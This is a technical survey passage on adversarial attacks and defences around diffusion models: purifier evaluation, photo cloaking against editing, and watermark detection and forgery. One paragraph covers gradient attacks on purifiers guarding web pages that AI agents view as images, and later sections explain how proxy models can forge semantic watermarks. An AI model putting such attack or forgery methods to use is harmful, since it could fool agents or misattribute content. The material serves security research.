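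Tests can also overstate an attack's success. Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful as soon as one run gives a wrong label. If an image gets the wrong label by chance in 10 per cent of runs, the probability of at least one error in 20 runs is 88 per cent. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.88 per cent for continuous diffusion, while Du and colleagues measured 55.49 per cent for the same attack.

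### Stand-ins for a purifier

As with inversion, an attacker can use a surrogate to avoid backpropagating through the purifier's long chain of steps. *NADD* (2026) says that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy, and describes a shorter version of the purifier, with fewer and longer steps, as the most precise approximation of the gradient. This shorter version is still a diffusion process and uses the same denoising network.

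*Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack through a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, trained separately to imitate the purifier. It produced no practical gradients and left accuracy at 69 per cent. In a second experiment, which computed the gradient through the entire defence, accuracy fell to 28.1 per cent on average, but the attack took two days on two A100 processors. Surrogate encoders might fail as the U-Net did, although the experiment was limited and a purifier's random output is harder to imitate than a fixed inversion.

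Exact gradients thus worked well for diffusion purifiers but poorly for Defense-GAN, possibly because the image enters the two computations at different points. A purifier starts with the image and alters it step by step, so a change in the image directly affects the output. Defense-GAN starts with random codes, and the image influences them only through the optimiser's steps.

Some new defences are still tested with approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which cleans images by minimising an expected reconstruction error, reports 69.08 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step BPDA attack, compared with 39.16 per cent for the best earlier method. It acknowledges that the gradient is approximate and also uses 200-step attacks. But extra steps don't help if the gradient points the wrong way, and Du and colleagues say that BPDA has given a false sense of security for energy-based purifiers.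 The result needs to be checked with exact gradients, or with another attack that doesn't depend on the approximation.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies several of these lessons to purifiers for web pages that AI agents view as images. Its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 percentage points, so the original attack had stopped too early. A later check for masked gradients raised the perturbation budget to as much as 128 out of 255 on ten pages, and two purifiers still had accuracies of 30 and 35 per cent.

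A budget of 128 is enough to turn any page a uniform grey, and the agent can then only guess. Whether 30 to 35 per cent is evidence of a masked gradient therefore depends on how often a guess would be right.

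## Inverting diffusion models, where the steps can be differentiated

Image editing tools built on diffusion models also invert photographs, recovering the noise from which the model would generate the photograph. They then run the model again with a different text prompt, for example to turn a rabbit into a cat while keeping the rest of the picture the same. The usual method, DDIM inversion, makes a fixed number of network calls and doesn't search, so the chain rule gives its derivative directly. The main obstacle to computing that derivative is memory.

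### DDIM inversion step by step

Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, works on compressed images. Its image encoder, V, compresses a photograph x into a latent z₀ with about 48 times fewer numbers. The encoders in earlier sections recover the latent code, but V doesn't, because the latent code here is the noise z_T from which generation starts.

Between the two lie T noise levels. At level t, the latent is a mixture

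z_t = √ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the clean end to almost 0 at the noisy end. A trained network, ε_θ(z_t, t), estimates the noise in the mixture. DDIM sampling (from "denoising diffusion implicit models") generates an image by repeating two operations:

1. Remove the estimated noise to get a guess at the clean latent: ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.
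2. Mix this guess with the same estimated noise at the next lower level: z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε_θ(z_t, t).

DDIM adds no fresh noise along the way, so the same z_T always gives the same image. With y_t = z_t/√ᾱ_t and s_t = √(1/ᾱ_t − 1), the two operations combine into

y_{t−1} = y_t − (s_t − s_{t−1}) ε_θ(z_t, t)

Running this backwards means adding the noise estimate instead of subtracting it. But the estimate requires z_t, which the inversion hasn't found yet. DDIM inversion uses the latent it already has:

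y_t ≈ y_{t−1} + (s_t − s_{t−1}) ε_θ(z_{t−1}, t)

The approximation is good when neighbouring latents are similar. Dai, Hayder and colleagues (2026) explain in *BiFM* that it becomes unreliable with few steps, because the noise estimate then changes a lot from one step to the next.

For example, suppose a generation step of size h subtracts h times the current value. One step of size 0.5 turns 1 into 0.5. The reverse step should add 0.5 × 1 to recover the original value, but it adds 0.5 × 0.5 and returns 0.75. With ten steps of size 0.05, inversion returns 0.975, and with fifty steps of size 0.01, it returns 0.995.

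This error is a bigger problem for the person editing the photograph than for the person cloaking it. In the one-step example, the exact inverse has a derivative of 2, while DDIM inversion has a derivative of 1.5. The person cloaking the photograph needs the 1.5, because the editor's software uses DDIM inversion.

### Backpropagating one step at a time

In terms of the latents themselves, each inversion step is

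z_t = a_t z_{t−1} + b_t ε_θ(z_{t−1}, t)

where the noise schedule determines the numbers a_t and b_t. Let g_t be the gradient of the defender's goal with respect to z_t. The chain rule gives

g_{t−1} = a_t g_t + b_t (∂ε_θ/∂z)ᵀ g_t

The last term is a vector-Jacobian product. Backpropagation through one network call computes it without building the Jacobian, which would have 268 million entries for a latent of 16,384 numbers.

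GAN inversion by optimisation is harder to differentiate than DDIM inversion. Each optimisation step already contains a gradient, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives, whereas differentiating a DDIM step requires only first derivatives. The result of the optimisation can also change abruptly, for example when it uses random restarts. DDIM inversion starts from the photograph itself, so it always produces the same code for a given photograph, number of steps and prompt.

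Recording the whole chain would still take a lot of memory. Checkpointing avoids most of this memory use, as it does for unrolled optimisers. The program stores only the latents z₀ to z_T, which take up less than 1 megabyte for ten steps, and computes the vector-Jacobian products one step at a time from z_T back to z₀. A final backward pass through the image encoder gives the gradient with respect to the pixels.

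### Two ways to disturb the inversion

Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, use this gradient to cloak photographs. They credit the step-by-step products to an earlier method, FlowGrad. Their DDIM Inversion Attack (DIA) has two versions:

- DIA-PT, for "process trajectory", maximises ‖z_T(x + δ) − V(x + δ)‖², the squared distance between the recovered noise and the compressed image it came from.
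- DIA-R, for "reconstruction", inverts the cloaked photograph, generates an image from the recovered noise, and maximises the squared distance between this reconstruction and the starting point.

Neither version compares the recovered noise with the noise from the original photograph, as UnGANable's Cloak v0 does with GAN codes.

DIA-R depends on DDIM inversion being inexact. If the inversion were exact, generation would return the starting latent for every photograph, and the objective and its gradient would be zero for any cloak. In the one-step example, the reconstruction of any value is 0.75 times that value, which leaves an error that the cloak can enlarge.

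Hong and colleagues built each cloak in 20 gradient steps, with ten DDIM steps for inversion and, in DIA-R, ten more for reconstruction. DIA-PT took about 40 seconds per image and DIA-R about 1 minute 50 seconds, and both used 6 to 7 gigabytes of memory. A single DIA-PT gradient therefore takes about 2 seconds. The estimate for an unrolled StyleGAN inversion was nearly three minutes, though on different hardware.

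### Results on nine kinds of editing

Hong and colleagues tested the cloaks on PIE-Bench, a collection of 700 images with editing instructions, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They paired four inversion methods with several editing methods, in nine combinations. For each combination, they used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to measure how well the edited image matched the new prompt. A lower score suggests that the cloak disrupted the edit.

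| Inversion and editing method | No cloak | PhotoGuard | Glaze | AdvDM | SDS | PID | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, plain | 25.71 | 24.64 | 25.51 | 24.52 | 24.21 | 21.21 | 23.46 | 23.46 |
| DDIM, MasaCtrl | 24.95 | 22.89 | 23.85 | 22.32 | 23.13 | 23.82 | 18.31 | 19.32 |
| DDIM, PnP | 26.14 | 24.74 | 26.02 | 23.25 | 23.44 | 25.68 | 20.77 | 18.43 |
| DDIM, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.91 | 25.93 | 25.94 | 26.15 | 25.94 | 25.96 | 26.04 | 26.02 |
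| Null-text, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.58 | 24.03 | 25.57 | 23.70 | 24.05 | 24.89 | 23.20 | 22.31 |
| Null-text, Proximal Guidance | 24.85 | 22.82 | 24.24 | 21.43 | 21.75 | 23.68 | 20.03 | 18.75 |
| Negative-prompt, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.46 | 21.69 | 24.10 | 18.99 | 19.86 | 23.22 | 17.49 | 15.06 |
| Negative-prompt, Proximal Guidance | 25.21 | 21.31 | 23.81 | 18.80 | 19.79 | 22.93 | 17.40 | 14.87 |
| Direct, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.83 | 26.04 | 26.68 | 26.29 | 25.75 | 26.94 | 26.06 | 26.31 |

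Both versions of DIA beat every earlier method in six of the nine pairings. With MasaCtrl, which reuses the network's attention to the original photograph, DIA-PT lowered the score from 24.95 to 18.31. Among the earlier methods, AdvDM lowered it the most, to 22.32, and PhotoGuard lowered it to 22.89.

Plain DDIM editing is a surprising exception. PID, which attacks only the image encoder, did better than DIA there, even though plain DDIM editing is the closest match to the chain that DIA differentiates.

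Hong and colleagues warn that a badly distorted picture can still get a good CLIP score if its content is roughly right, so they also measured how well edits preserved the parts of the picture that should stay the same. Averaged over all nine pairings, this score fell from 24.4 decibels without a cloak to about 19.6 with either PhotoGuard or AdvDM, 18.2 with DIA-PT, and 16.3 with DIA-R.

### The two pairings that resisted every cloak

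Prompt-to-Prompt edits a picture by changing the attention maps that connect its regions to the words of the prompt. When paired with either DDIM inversion or direct inversion, it scored about the same with or without a cloak. Hong and colleagues say that both pairings edit too aggressively and lose the original content even without a cloak. A cloak can't do much against an editor that largely ignores the photograph, but a manipulator who wants to keep the person recognisable has little use for such an editor.

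This explanation fits DDIM inversion better than direct inversion. Direct inversion records the gap between the inversion and reconstruction paths and adds it back during generation, which cancels the errors that DIA-R is meant to enlarge. In their supplement, Hong and colleagues also attribute this pairing's resistance to the corrected path.

If so, direct inversion is a more serious problem for the defender, because its inventors say the correction takes three lines of code. Preservation scores for this pairing alone would help settle this, but Hong and colleagues report only the average.

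### Objective, step count and compression

The exact gradient doesn't account for all of DIA's advantage. Hong and colleagues tried a third version, DIA-MT, which differentiates the same chain but subtracts a scaled-down copy of the compressed image, instead of the full one, from the noise. With MasaCtrl, DIA-MT scored 21.86, much closer to AdvDM's 22.32 than to DIA-PT's 18.31, and AdvDM beat it in five of the nine pairings. A defender who computes the exact gradient can therefore do worse than one who uses a shortcut with a better objective.

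The chain that DIA differentiates is itself a surrogate, because manipulators usually run more than ten steps. On 140 images with plain DDIM editing, the CLIP scores were:

| Steps in the edit | No cloak | PhotoGuard | SDS | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.18 | 22.21 | 22.90 | 20.27 | 21.26 |
| 50 | 25.59 | 23.75 | 24.06 | 23.10 | 22.95 |
| 1,000 | 25.77 | 24.42 | 24.70 | 24.24 | 24.26 |

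At 1,000 steps, DIA-PT leads PhotoGuard by only 0.18. Hong and colleagues call DIA robust even in this setting, but a manipulator willing to run that many steps can undo much of its effect. They suggest that smaller steps give the model more chances to repair the damage. The mismatch between 1,000 steps and the ten-step chain may also contribute.

Using a chain of twenty steps instead of ten to build the cloaks strengthened DIA-R, lowering its score for plain DDIM editing from 23.47 to 22.09, but weakened DIA-PT, whose score rose from 23.46 to 24.14.

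JPEG compression removes much of the effect as well. After compression at quality 70, plain DDIM editing scored 25.51 with DIA-PT and 25.01 with DIA-R, close to the 25.71 without a cloak. With SDS it scored 24.24, nearly the same as before compression. The changes found using DIA's exact gradient evidently depend on fine detail, which JPEG discards.

Cloaks built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept some of their effect on later versions. On version 2.0, DIA-R lowered the score by 1.64 and DIA-PT by 0.62, compared with about 2.25 each on version 1.4.

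### How much of the chain to differentiate

The earlier methods save computation by leaving out parts of the chain. Glaze leaves out the most. It changes the features that an outside network extracts from the photograph, so the defender needs no access to the manipulator's model. But the outside network contains no information about how that model will process the change, and Glaze had the weakest effect of the earlier methods in most of the nine pairings. (It was designed to stop models from learning an artist's style, so editing isn't its main purpose.)

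PhotoGuard's encoder attack and PID use the pipeline's own image encoder. Their gradient is exact up to z₀ and takes only one pass through a fairly small network. It does not account for the denoising steps, which may amplify or correct a change in z₀.

AdvDM adds noise to the latent, runs the denoising network once, and changes the photograph to increase the error of the noise estimate. It differentiates the network at only one randomly chosen noise level at a time, so it can't account for how errors build up along the chain.

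SDS, named after score distillation sampling, does nearly the same but treats the Jacobian of the denoiser as the identity. For the error ‖ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε‖², the gradient with respect to z_t is

2 (∂ε_θ/∂z)ᵀ (ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε)

SDS drops the Jacobian and keeps only the difference in brackets, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through the largest network. This is a case of BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. In the table of nine pairings, AdvDM scored lower than SDS in six and higher in three, mostly by small margins, so dropping the Jacobian seems to lose little. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the Jacobian, because SDS also lowers the error, whereas AdvDM raises it.

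The same shortcut would be much cruder over a whole chain. Replacing ∂ε_θ/∂z with the identity turns each backward step into g_{t−1} = (a_t + b_t) g_t, so the gradient would change only in length between the noise and the compressed image.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, compared several of these choices on Stable Diffusion 3, with the same number of gradient steps for each. The editors in this test follow written instructions without inverting the photograph, so the chain consists of the editing steps themselves. Two vision-language models judged whether each edit had failed. The defender knew one instruction while building the cloak, and the manipulator then tried both that instruction and new ones:

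| Method | What the gradient passes through | Seconds per image | Failed edits, known instruction | Failed edits, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Image encoder | 8.4 | 58% | 67% |
| SDS | Image encoder, with the identity for the denoiser | 10.7 | 64% | 69% |
| AdvDM | Image encoder and one denoising call | 14.9 | 84% | 68% |
| SPIN | Image encoder, the start of the chain and a jump to its end | 16.0 | 90% | 85% |
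| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | The whole chain | 311.0 | 66% | 64% |

Differentiating the whole chain took 37 times as long as attacking the encoder, and it was no more effective with new instructions. The structural similarity between edits with and without the cloak followed the same pattern. For the known instruction, it was 0.57 with the diffusion attack, well below the 0.67 with the encoder attack, but for new instructions it was 0.70 with the diffusion attack and 0.69 with the encoder attack. The exact gradient had fitted the cloak to one instruction. DIA should have less of this problem, because it differentiates the inversion, which comes before the manipulator's edit.

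SPIN runs the beginning of the chain and then uses the first of the two DDIM operations, or its equivalent for newer models, to estimate the final latent in one step. It averages over four random continuations so the cloak doesn't depend on a single path. This surrogate for the rest of the chain needs no training, and in this test it gave a more useful gradient than the chain itself. However, SPIN's designers ran the test themselves, and the 20 gradient steps they allowed may have been too few for the slower attack.

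In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) train one pattern in advance and add it to every image, which avoids computing gradients for each photograph.

### Inversions that search again

Some methods improve on DDIM inversion by adding an optimiser, which brings back the difficulties of GAN inversion. The best known is null-text inversion. Text-guided models run the denoiser both with the prompt and with an empty one, then amplify the difference between the two results, which also amplifies the inversion's errors. To correct for this, null-text inversion first runs DDIM inversion, then optimises the empty prompt's embedding (its numerical form) so that generation retraces the inversion path.

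The recovered noise still comes from the DDIM chain, so its gradient is as easy to compute as before. But the finished edit also depends on the optimised embeddings, so a defender who wants its exact gradient has to unroll the optimisation or differentiate it implicitly.

Negative-prompt inversion skips the search and uses the embedding of the original prompt. In the table of nine pairings, with Prompt-to-Prompt as the editor, DIA-R lowered the score by 10.4 under negative-prompt inversion but by only 3.3 under null-text inversion. The search therefore helps the manipulator, probably by fitting the embeddings to the cloaked photograph and so repairing part of the damage. *Optimal Transport for Rectified Flow Image Editing* (2025) objects to null-text inversion because the search takes so much computation.

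Fixed-point inversion reduces the approximation error by repeatedly feeding its current estimate of the unknown latent into the network to compute a better one. In the one-number example, the update is z ← 0.5 + 0.5z. Starting from DDIM inversion's 0.75, it gives 0.875, then 0.938, and is within 0.001 of the correct value, 1, after eight updates.

If the updates converge, the implicit formula applies to each step. When generation computes z_{t−1} = z_t − h u(z_t), the exact inverse has the derivative

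dz_t/dz_{t−1} = (I − h ∂u/∂z)⁻¹

which is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 in the example. Someone who stops after a fixed number of updates can instead backpropagate through them one at a time, since each is only another network call. But a chain of 165 calls takes about 16 times as long to differentiate as DIA's ten.

The updates don't always converge to the same point. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (Kim, Yoon and Hong, 2026) studies rectified flows, which replace the noise estimate with a velocity along a nearly straight path from noise to image. Fixed-point inversion of the same image from 16 random starts gave results that nearly satisfied the equation but lay much further apart than the remaining error would explain, so the equation apparently has several solutions. If a small change to the photograph sends the updates to another solution, the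 recovered noise jumps, as the recovered code can with a GAN.

The choice of solution also affects accuracy. With about 165 network calls for each method, plain fixed-point inversion reconstructed images at 15.1 decibels, worse than the simple reverse step's 19.5. Kim and colleagues' method, which favours solutions that keep the path straight, reached 28.3.

More accurate inversion should also weaken DIA-R, which works by enlarging an existing reconstruction error. Hong and colleagues didn't include fixed-point inversion in their tests. Other corrections keep the chain simple, such as the one in *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026), which needs no training or extra network calls and so should add little to the work of computing a gradient.

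### Trained networks in place of the chain

DDIM inversion works poorly for models that generate an image in one or a few steps, because its approximation becomes inaccurate when the steps are large. *InverFill* (2026) and several other methods instead use a trained network that maps the image to its noise in one pass, which is encoder-based inversion applied to diffusion models.

SwiftEdit, an early example, trains an inversion network about as large as its 866-million-parameter generator. According to *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025), SwiftEdit's network trains first on images from a one-step generator and then on real ones. *Inverse-and-Edit* instead trains two small add-ons to an existing model, one for inversion and one for generation, in 300 to 600 iterations. It reports that training only the inversion add-on was unstable because the generator hadn't adapted to the noise it received.

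It also warns that a bad code can pass simple statistical tests. A compressed image rescaled to the mean and variance of random noise passes a common test for noise perfectly, even though it still contains the picture and has 16.9 times as much low-frequency energy as real noise.

Dai and colleagues train a single network for both directions. Given two times, it predicts the average velocity between them, and a penalty encourages the image-to-noise prediction to be the exact opposite of the noise-to-image prediction. Inversion then takes a single step, which adds the predicted velocity to the compressed image.

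The defender's work is easier when the manipulator uses such a network and its weights are available. The defender can then compute the gradient in one backward pass, without a surrogate, as with UnGANable's Cloak v2.

A trained inverter could also serve as a surrogate for DDIM inversion, and it would mostly avoid one weakness of GAN encoders. A GAN's code is much smaller than its image, so the condition J_E J = I doesn't determine how the encoder responds to off-range changes. In a diffusion model, the noise has as many numbers as the compressed image, so J is square. If J is invertible, the condition implies J_E = J⁻¹.

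The encoder can still have small, rapid errors that spoil its gradient, and it may be wrong for images unlike those in its training set. It also offers less benefit than with GANs, because the exact gradient of a ten-step chain takes only about 2 seconds to compute.

### Editors that no longer invert

Newer editors often skip the inversion. FlowEdit, described in *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (2026), adds the same random noise to the original image and to the current version of the edit. It computes the model's velocity for the original with the old prompt and for the edit with the new prompt, then moves the edit by the difference. FlowEdit never computes a code for the photograph, so DIA's objectives don't apply. *SteerFlow* (2026) argues that FlowEdit's results can vary a lot with the random seed, and returns to inversion to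 keep the edit close to the original.

Other current editors, such as FLUX.2, use the photograph as a reference while generating a new picture. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, consider it impractical to backpropagate through the whole generation process of such large models. Their method makes the network's attention to the photograph less selective. The real editing path depends on an instruction that the defender doesn't know, so *VETO* uses an empty instruction and approximates each point on the path by adding noise to the compressed photograph.

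In one set of 300 edits with FLUX.2, human raters accepted 67 per cent without a cloak, 1.7 per cent with VETO at a budget of 4, and 9.3 per cent with PhotoGuard's encoder attack at a budget of 16. On a second editor, FIBO-Edit, raters accepted 65 per cent without a cloak, 22 per cent with VETO at a budget of 8, and 41 per cent with PhotoGuard at 32. An attack on the image encoder alone therefore still works on some current editors, though it needs a more visible change.

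*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) lists Flux-Guard as an early method that also controls the generation path of FLUX-style editors. This newer work still includes no independent test of DIA. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) cites DIA, but the comparisons in *SPIN*, *VETO* and *Copying As Defense* (2026) leave it out.

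## Watermarks read from recovered noise

Some newer image editors no longer invert photographs, but one kind of watermark detector still depends on inversion. A company that runs a diffusion model places a pattern in the starting noise of each image. It can later check whether its model generated an image by inverting the image and looking for the pattern in the recovered noise. Compression or blurring is less likely to destroy this pattern than one added to the finished pixels, because it influences the whole picture.

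*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two schemes on which most later work builds. One of them, Tree-Ring, places concentric circles in the Fourier transform of the noise, which represents the noise as a sum of waves. The detector compares the recovered waves with the expected ones and accepts the image as watermarked if the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

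Gaussian Shading hides a message, typically 256 bits long, in the noise from which an image is generated. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 this noise consists of 16,384 numbers, enough for 64 copies of each bit. The method encrypts the copies so that they look random, then uses each encrypted bit to set the sign of one number. The result still looks like ordinary noise. The detector inverts the image, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

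In the tests by Lee and colleagues, an image counts as watermarked if about 181 of the 256 bits match. An unrelated image matches about 128 and has roughly a 1 in 70 billion chance of reaching 181. Even a company that compares each image with the messages of 100,000 users would raise a false alarm about once in a million images.

### How much error a detector tolerates

The recovered noise is never exact. One way to measure its accuracy is its correlation with the original noise, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated noise. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is c, the detector reads each sign correctly with probability

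1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

The majority vote turns a small advantage per sign into a large one per bit:

| Correlation | Correct signs | Correct bits out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 85% | 256 |
| 0.40 | 63% | 252 |
| 0.17 | 55% | 206 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 178 |
| 0 | 50% | 128 |

At a correlation of 0.4, more than a third of the signs are wrong, but the vote corrects nearly all the bits. The threshold of 181 bits corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11. (The calculation assumes that the 64 copies fail independently, which is optimistic if someone has cropped the image.)

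A detector can also compare the recovered noise directly with noise the company has used. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Arabi, Feuer and colleagues (2024) found an average correlation of 0.888 for images from their own model, with a standard deviation of 0.053. For unrelated images, the average was 0 and the standard deviation was 0.008. They set the threshold at 0.5, about 7 standard deviations below the average for their own model's images and 60 above the average for unrelated ones.

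A threshold of 0.1 would still exclude unrelated images and accept genuine images that are much more damaged, but it would also accept more forgeries.

Other researchers report the mean squared error per number instead of the correlation. If both sets of noise have a variance of 1, this error is 2(1 − c), where c is the correlation. An error of 0.2 then means a correlation of 0.9, and unrelated noise has an error of 2.

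### A one-step inverter trained for detection

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FARI* that detectors and editors need different kinds of inversion. An editor usually starts with a clean image, so the approximation errors of DDIM inversion matter. A detector often receives a compressed or cropped image, and this damage causes a much larger error. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the squared error of 50-step DDIM inversion was 0.21 for clean images and 0.97 on average for damaged ones.

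More exact inversion did not improve watermark detection in damaged images. ExactDPM, which uses gradient descent to reduce the inversion error, needed more than 150 network calls but detected Tree-Ring in 90.6 per cent of damaged images, compared with 96.2 per cent for DDIM. For cropped images, the rates were 57.1 per cent for ExactDPM and 100 per cent for DDIM. Yang and colleagues explain that the optimiser tries to fill in the missing content, which can lead it to the wrong noise.

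FARI replaces the 50 network calls with a single one. Training works as follows:

1. Draw random noise and generate an image from it in 20 steps, using a caption from a set of 1,000.
2. Damage the image with a randomly chosen distortion, such as compression, blur or cropping.
3. Pass the damaged image through the image encoder, then run the denoising network once to predict the original noise.
4. Adjust a small add-on to the network to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

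This is the basic method for a surrogate encoder, with damage added to the images. The company switches the add-on off when it generates images, so their quality doesn't change. Training took about 70 minutes on one A6000 GPU, and FARI overtook 50-step DDIM inversion after about 20 minutes. One call with the add-on takes 0.036 seconds, which makes FARI roughly 34 times faster than 50 ordinary calls, at about 1.2 seconds.

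Yang and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 new prompts. For Gaussian Shading they measured the share of correct bits, and for Tree-Ring the share of images detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Damage | Correct bits, DDIM | Correct bits, FARI | Tree-Ring detected, DDIM | Tree-Ring detected, FARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
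| Strong JPEG compression | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Random crop | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.9% | 98.2% | 72.6% | 97.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 93.7% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Changed brightness | 94.5% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 99.3% |

The largest gain is for Tree-Ring under Gaussian noise. Untrained one-step DDIM inversion already detected 90.3 per cent of these images, so part of the gain comes from taking fewer steps. But the same method detected only 70.9 per cent of the cropped images.

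Training on damaged images accounts for most of FARI's advantage. When Yang and colleagues trained it only on undamaged images, average Tree-Ring detection fell from 99.7 to 91.9 per cent, below that of 50-step DDIM. The training target mattered much less. A version trained to predict the noise DDIM recovers from the clean image, instead of the true noise, still reached 99.5 per cent.

Yang and colleagues did not train or test FARI on rotated or scaled images. Like other inversion-based detectors, FARI fails if the generator adds fresh random noise at each step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM was marginally better than FARI at reading bits from cropped images. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, average Tree-Ring detection on damaged images was 97.8 per cent with FARI and 16.1 per cent with a simple 20-step inversion.

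FARI's squared error makes its improvement look larger than it is for detection, so the detection rates are better evidence. Under Gaussian noise, the error was 0.73, compared with 1.19 for DDIM. But a network trained on squared error can reduce it just by shrinking its output. If the correlation is 0.4, multiplying the recovered noise by 0.4 lowers the error from 1.2 to 0.84 without changing any signs.

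A company can also keep the inversion fixed and train only the network that reads the message. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (Lei, Gai and colleagues, 2025) runs 25 steps of DDIM inversion and trains this network on damaged images. The network recovered 98.3 per cent of the bits from undamaged images and 93.9 per cent from damaged ones. Training it requires no gradient through the inversion, but it can't recover information that the inversion has lost.

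### What an opponent can do with the gradient

When a company uses FARI as its detector, the recovered noise is the trained inverter's own output, so the inverter's gradient is the true gradient of that noise, even for images where the noise is inaccurate. A surrogate encoder for a GAN, by contrast, replaces an optimiser and has to match the optimiser's gradient.

The step that reads the watermark may still block the gradient. Gaussian Shading counts signs, and the count changes in jumps. Computing a gradient through the whole detector requires a smooth substitute for the count, such as the correlation.

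If the company keeps DDIM inversion, FARI is again only a surrogate, and a poor one. Training has made FARI insensitive to damage that strongly affects DDIM inversion, so the two respond differently to the same change in the image.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step inverter may help an opponent remove watermarks, because the gradient no longer has to pass through a long chain of steps, but they leave this question to future work. The long chain never fully prevented such attacks, since a gradient through 50 steps would take about ten seconds at the speed of the ten-step cloaking method in the previous section. FARI should reduce that to a fraction of a second.

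The FARI paper's own tests give some evidence in the method's favour. They covered three removal methods that regenerate the image and one that optimises a small change to it within a budget of 4/255. Detection held up better with FARI than with DDIM, although the choice of watermark mattered more. But the optimisation ran for only five steps, and the paper doesn't say whether its gradient came from FARI. The system may therefore look robust because the search was weak, as with Defense-GAN.

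They call their training adversarial, but they apply ordinary distortions at random instead of searching for the most harmful change to each image. Random distortions mostly miss the directions in which a network is most sensitive. A fast inverter would make that search practical during training, so the company could benefit from the gradient too. Keeping the add-on secret would probably offer limited protection, since a similar one takes little time to train.

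### Inverting with a similar model

An outsider without the company's model can invert the company's images with a similar public model, called a proxy. Researchers have shown that this can be enough to forge the watermark on an image the company never made. The detector may then attribute harmful content to the company or one of its users.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the mismatch between models disturbs the noise. The table gives the squared error of the company's own inversion and the error after the noise has passed through a proxy, Stable Diffusion 2.1. It also shows how many forgeries made with that proxy the detectors accepted, in a separate experiment with 100 cover images and the longest forgery attempts:

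| Company's model | Error, own inversion | Error, with proxy | Tree-Ring forgeries accepted | Gaussian Shading forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 1.22 | 83% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.47 | 1.24 | 73% | 97% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.42 | 1.53 | 14% | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 63% | 94% |

The error rises from 0.25 to 0.62 even when the proxy is the same model, so the proxy figures evidently include the errors of making and inverting a second image as well as the mismatch between models.

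Using a different model makes the recovered noise much less accurate, but often still accurate enough for a forgery to succeed. An error of 1.22 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, the vote in Gaussian Shading still recovers nearly every bit, because of the same redundancy that helps the detector read damaged images. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have four times as many numbers in their noise, so each bit has 256 copies and the vote tolerates even more error.

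Lee and colleagues also present a theorem that a mismatched proxy can't reduce the error below a certain positive level. The proof assumes, rather than derives, that the mismatch between the models adds directly to the squared error, so the measurements are more convincing than the theorem. A minimum error prevents forgery only if it exceeds the detector's tolerance.

Lee and colleagues propose checking for forgery before reading the watermark, by comparing the recovered noise with the original. One version measures the correlation between the two, and another compares local patterns. With Tree-Ring on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy model, the correlation separated forged from genuine images perfectly. When both models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, it ranked a forgery as more suspicious than a genuine image 95.5 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues say the results for identical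 models are above 95.5 per cent, but their figures for Stable Diffusion 3 go down to 91.9 per cent.

Damaged genuine images make such a check harder. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DDIM inversion had an error of 1.19 on genuine images with added noise, almost the same as the 1.22 for forgeries of SDXL images. The models and conditions differ, but the similarity suggests that a strict limit on the error would also reject many genuine images. Lee and colleagues also warn that squared error alone isn't reliable when images are damaged.

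### Secret noise and secret matrices

Arabi and colleagues use the noise itself as the watermark. Their method, WIND, generates each of 100,000 possible noise patterns from an index and a secret key, so an outsider who discovers one pattern can't work out the others. Comparing an image's recovered noise with all 100,000 patterns is slow, so WIND also adds a Fourier pattern that marks the noise as belonging to one of, for example, 2,048 groups. The detector first finds the group and then compares the recovered noise with the roughly 49 patterns in it.

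The group pattern is the least robust part of the method. After cropping and rescaling, the two-stage search identified the correct noise in only 6 per cent of images. Searching all the patterns whenever the group contained no match raised this to 93 per cent.

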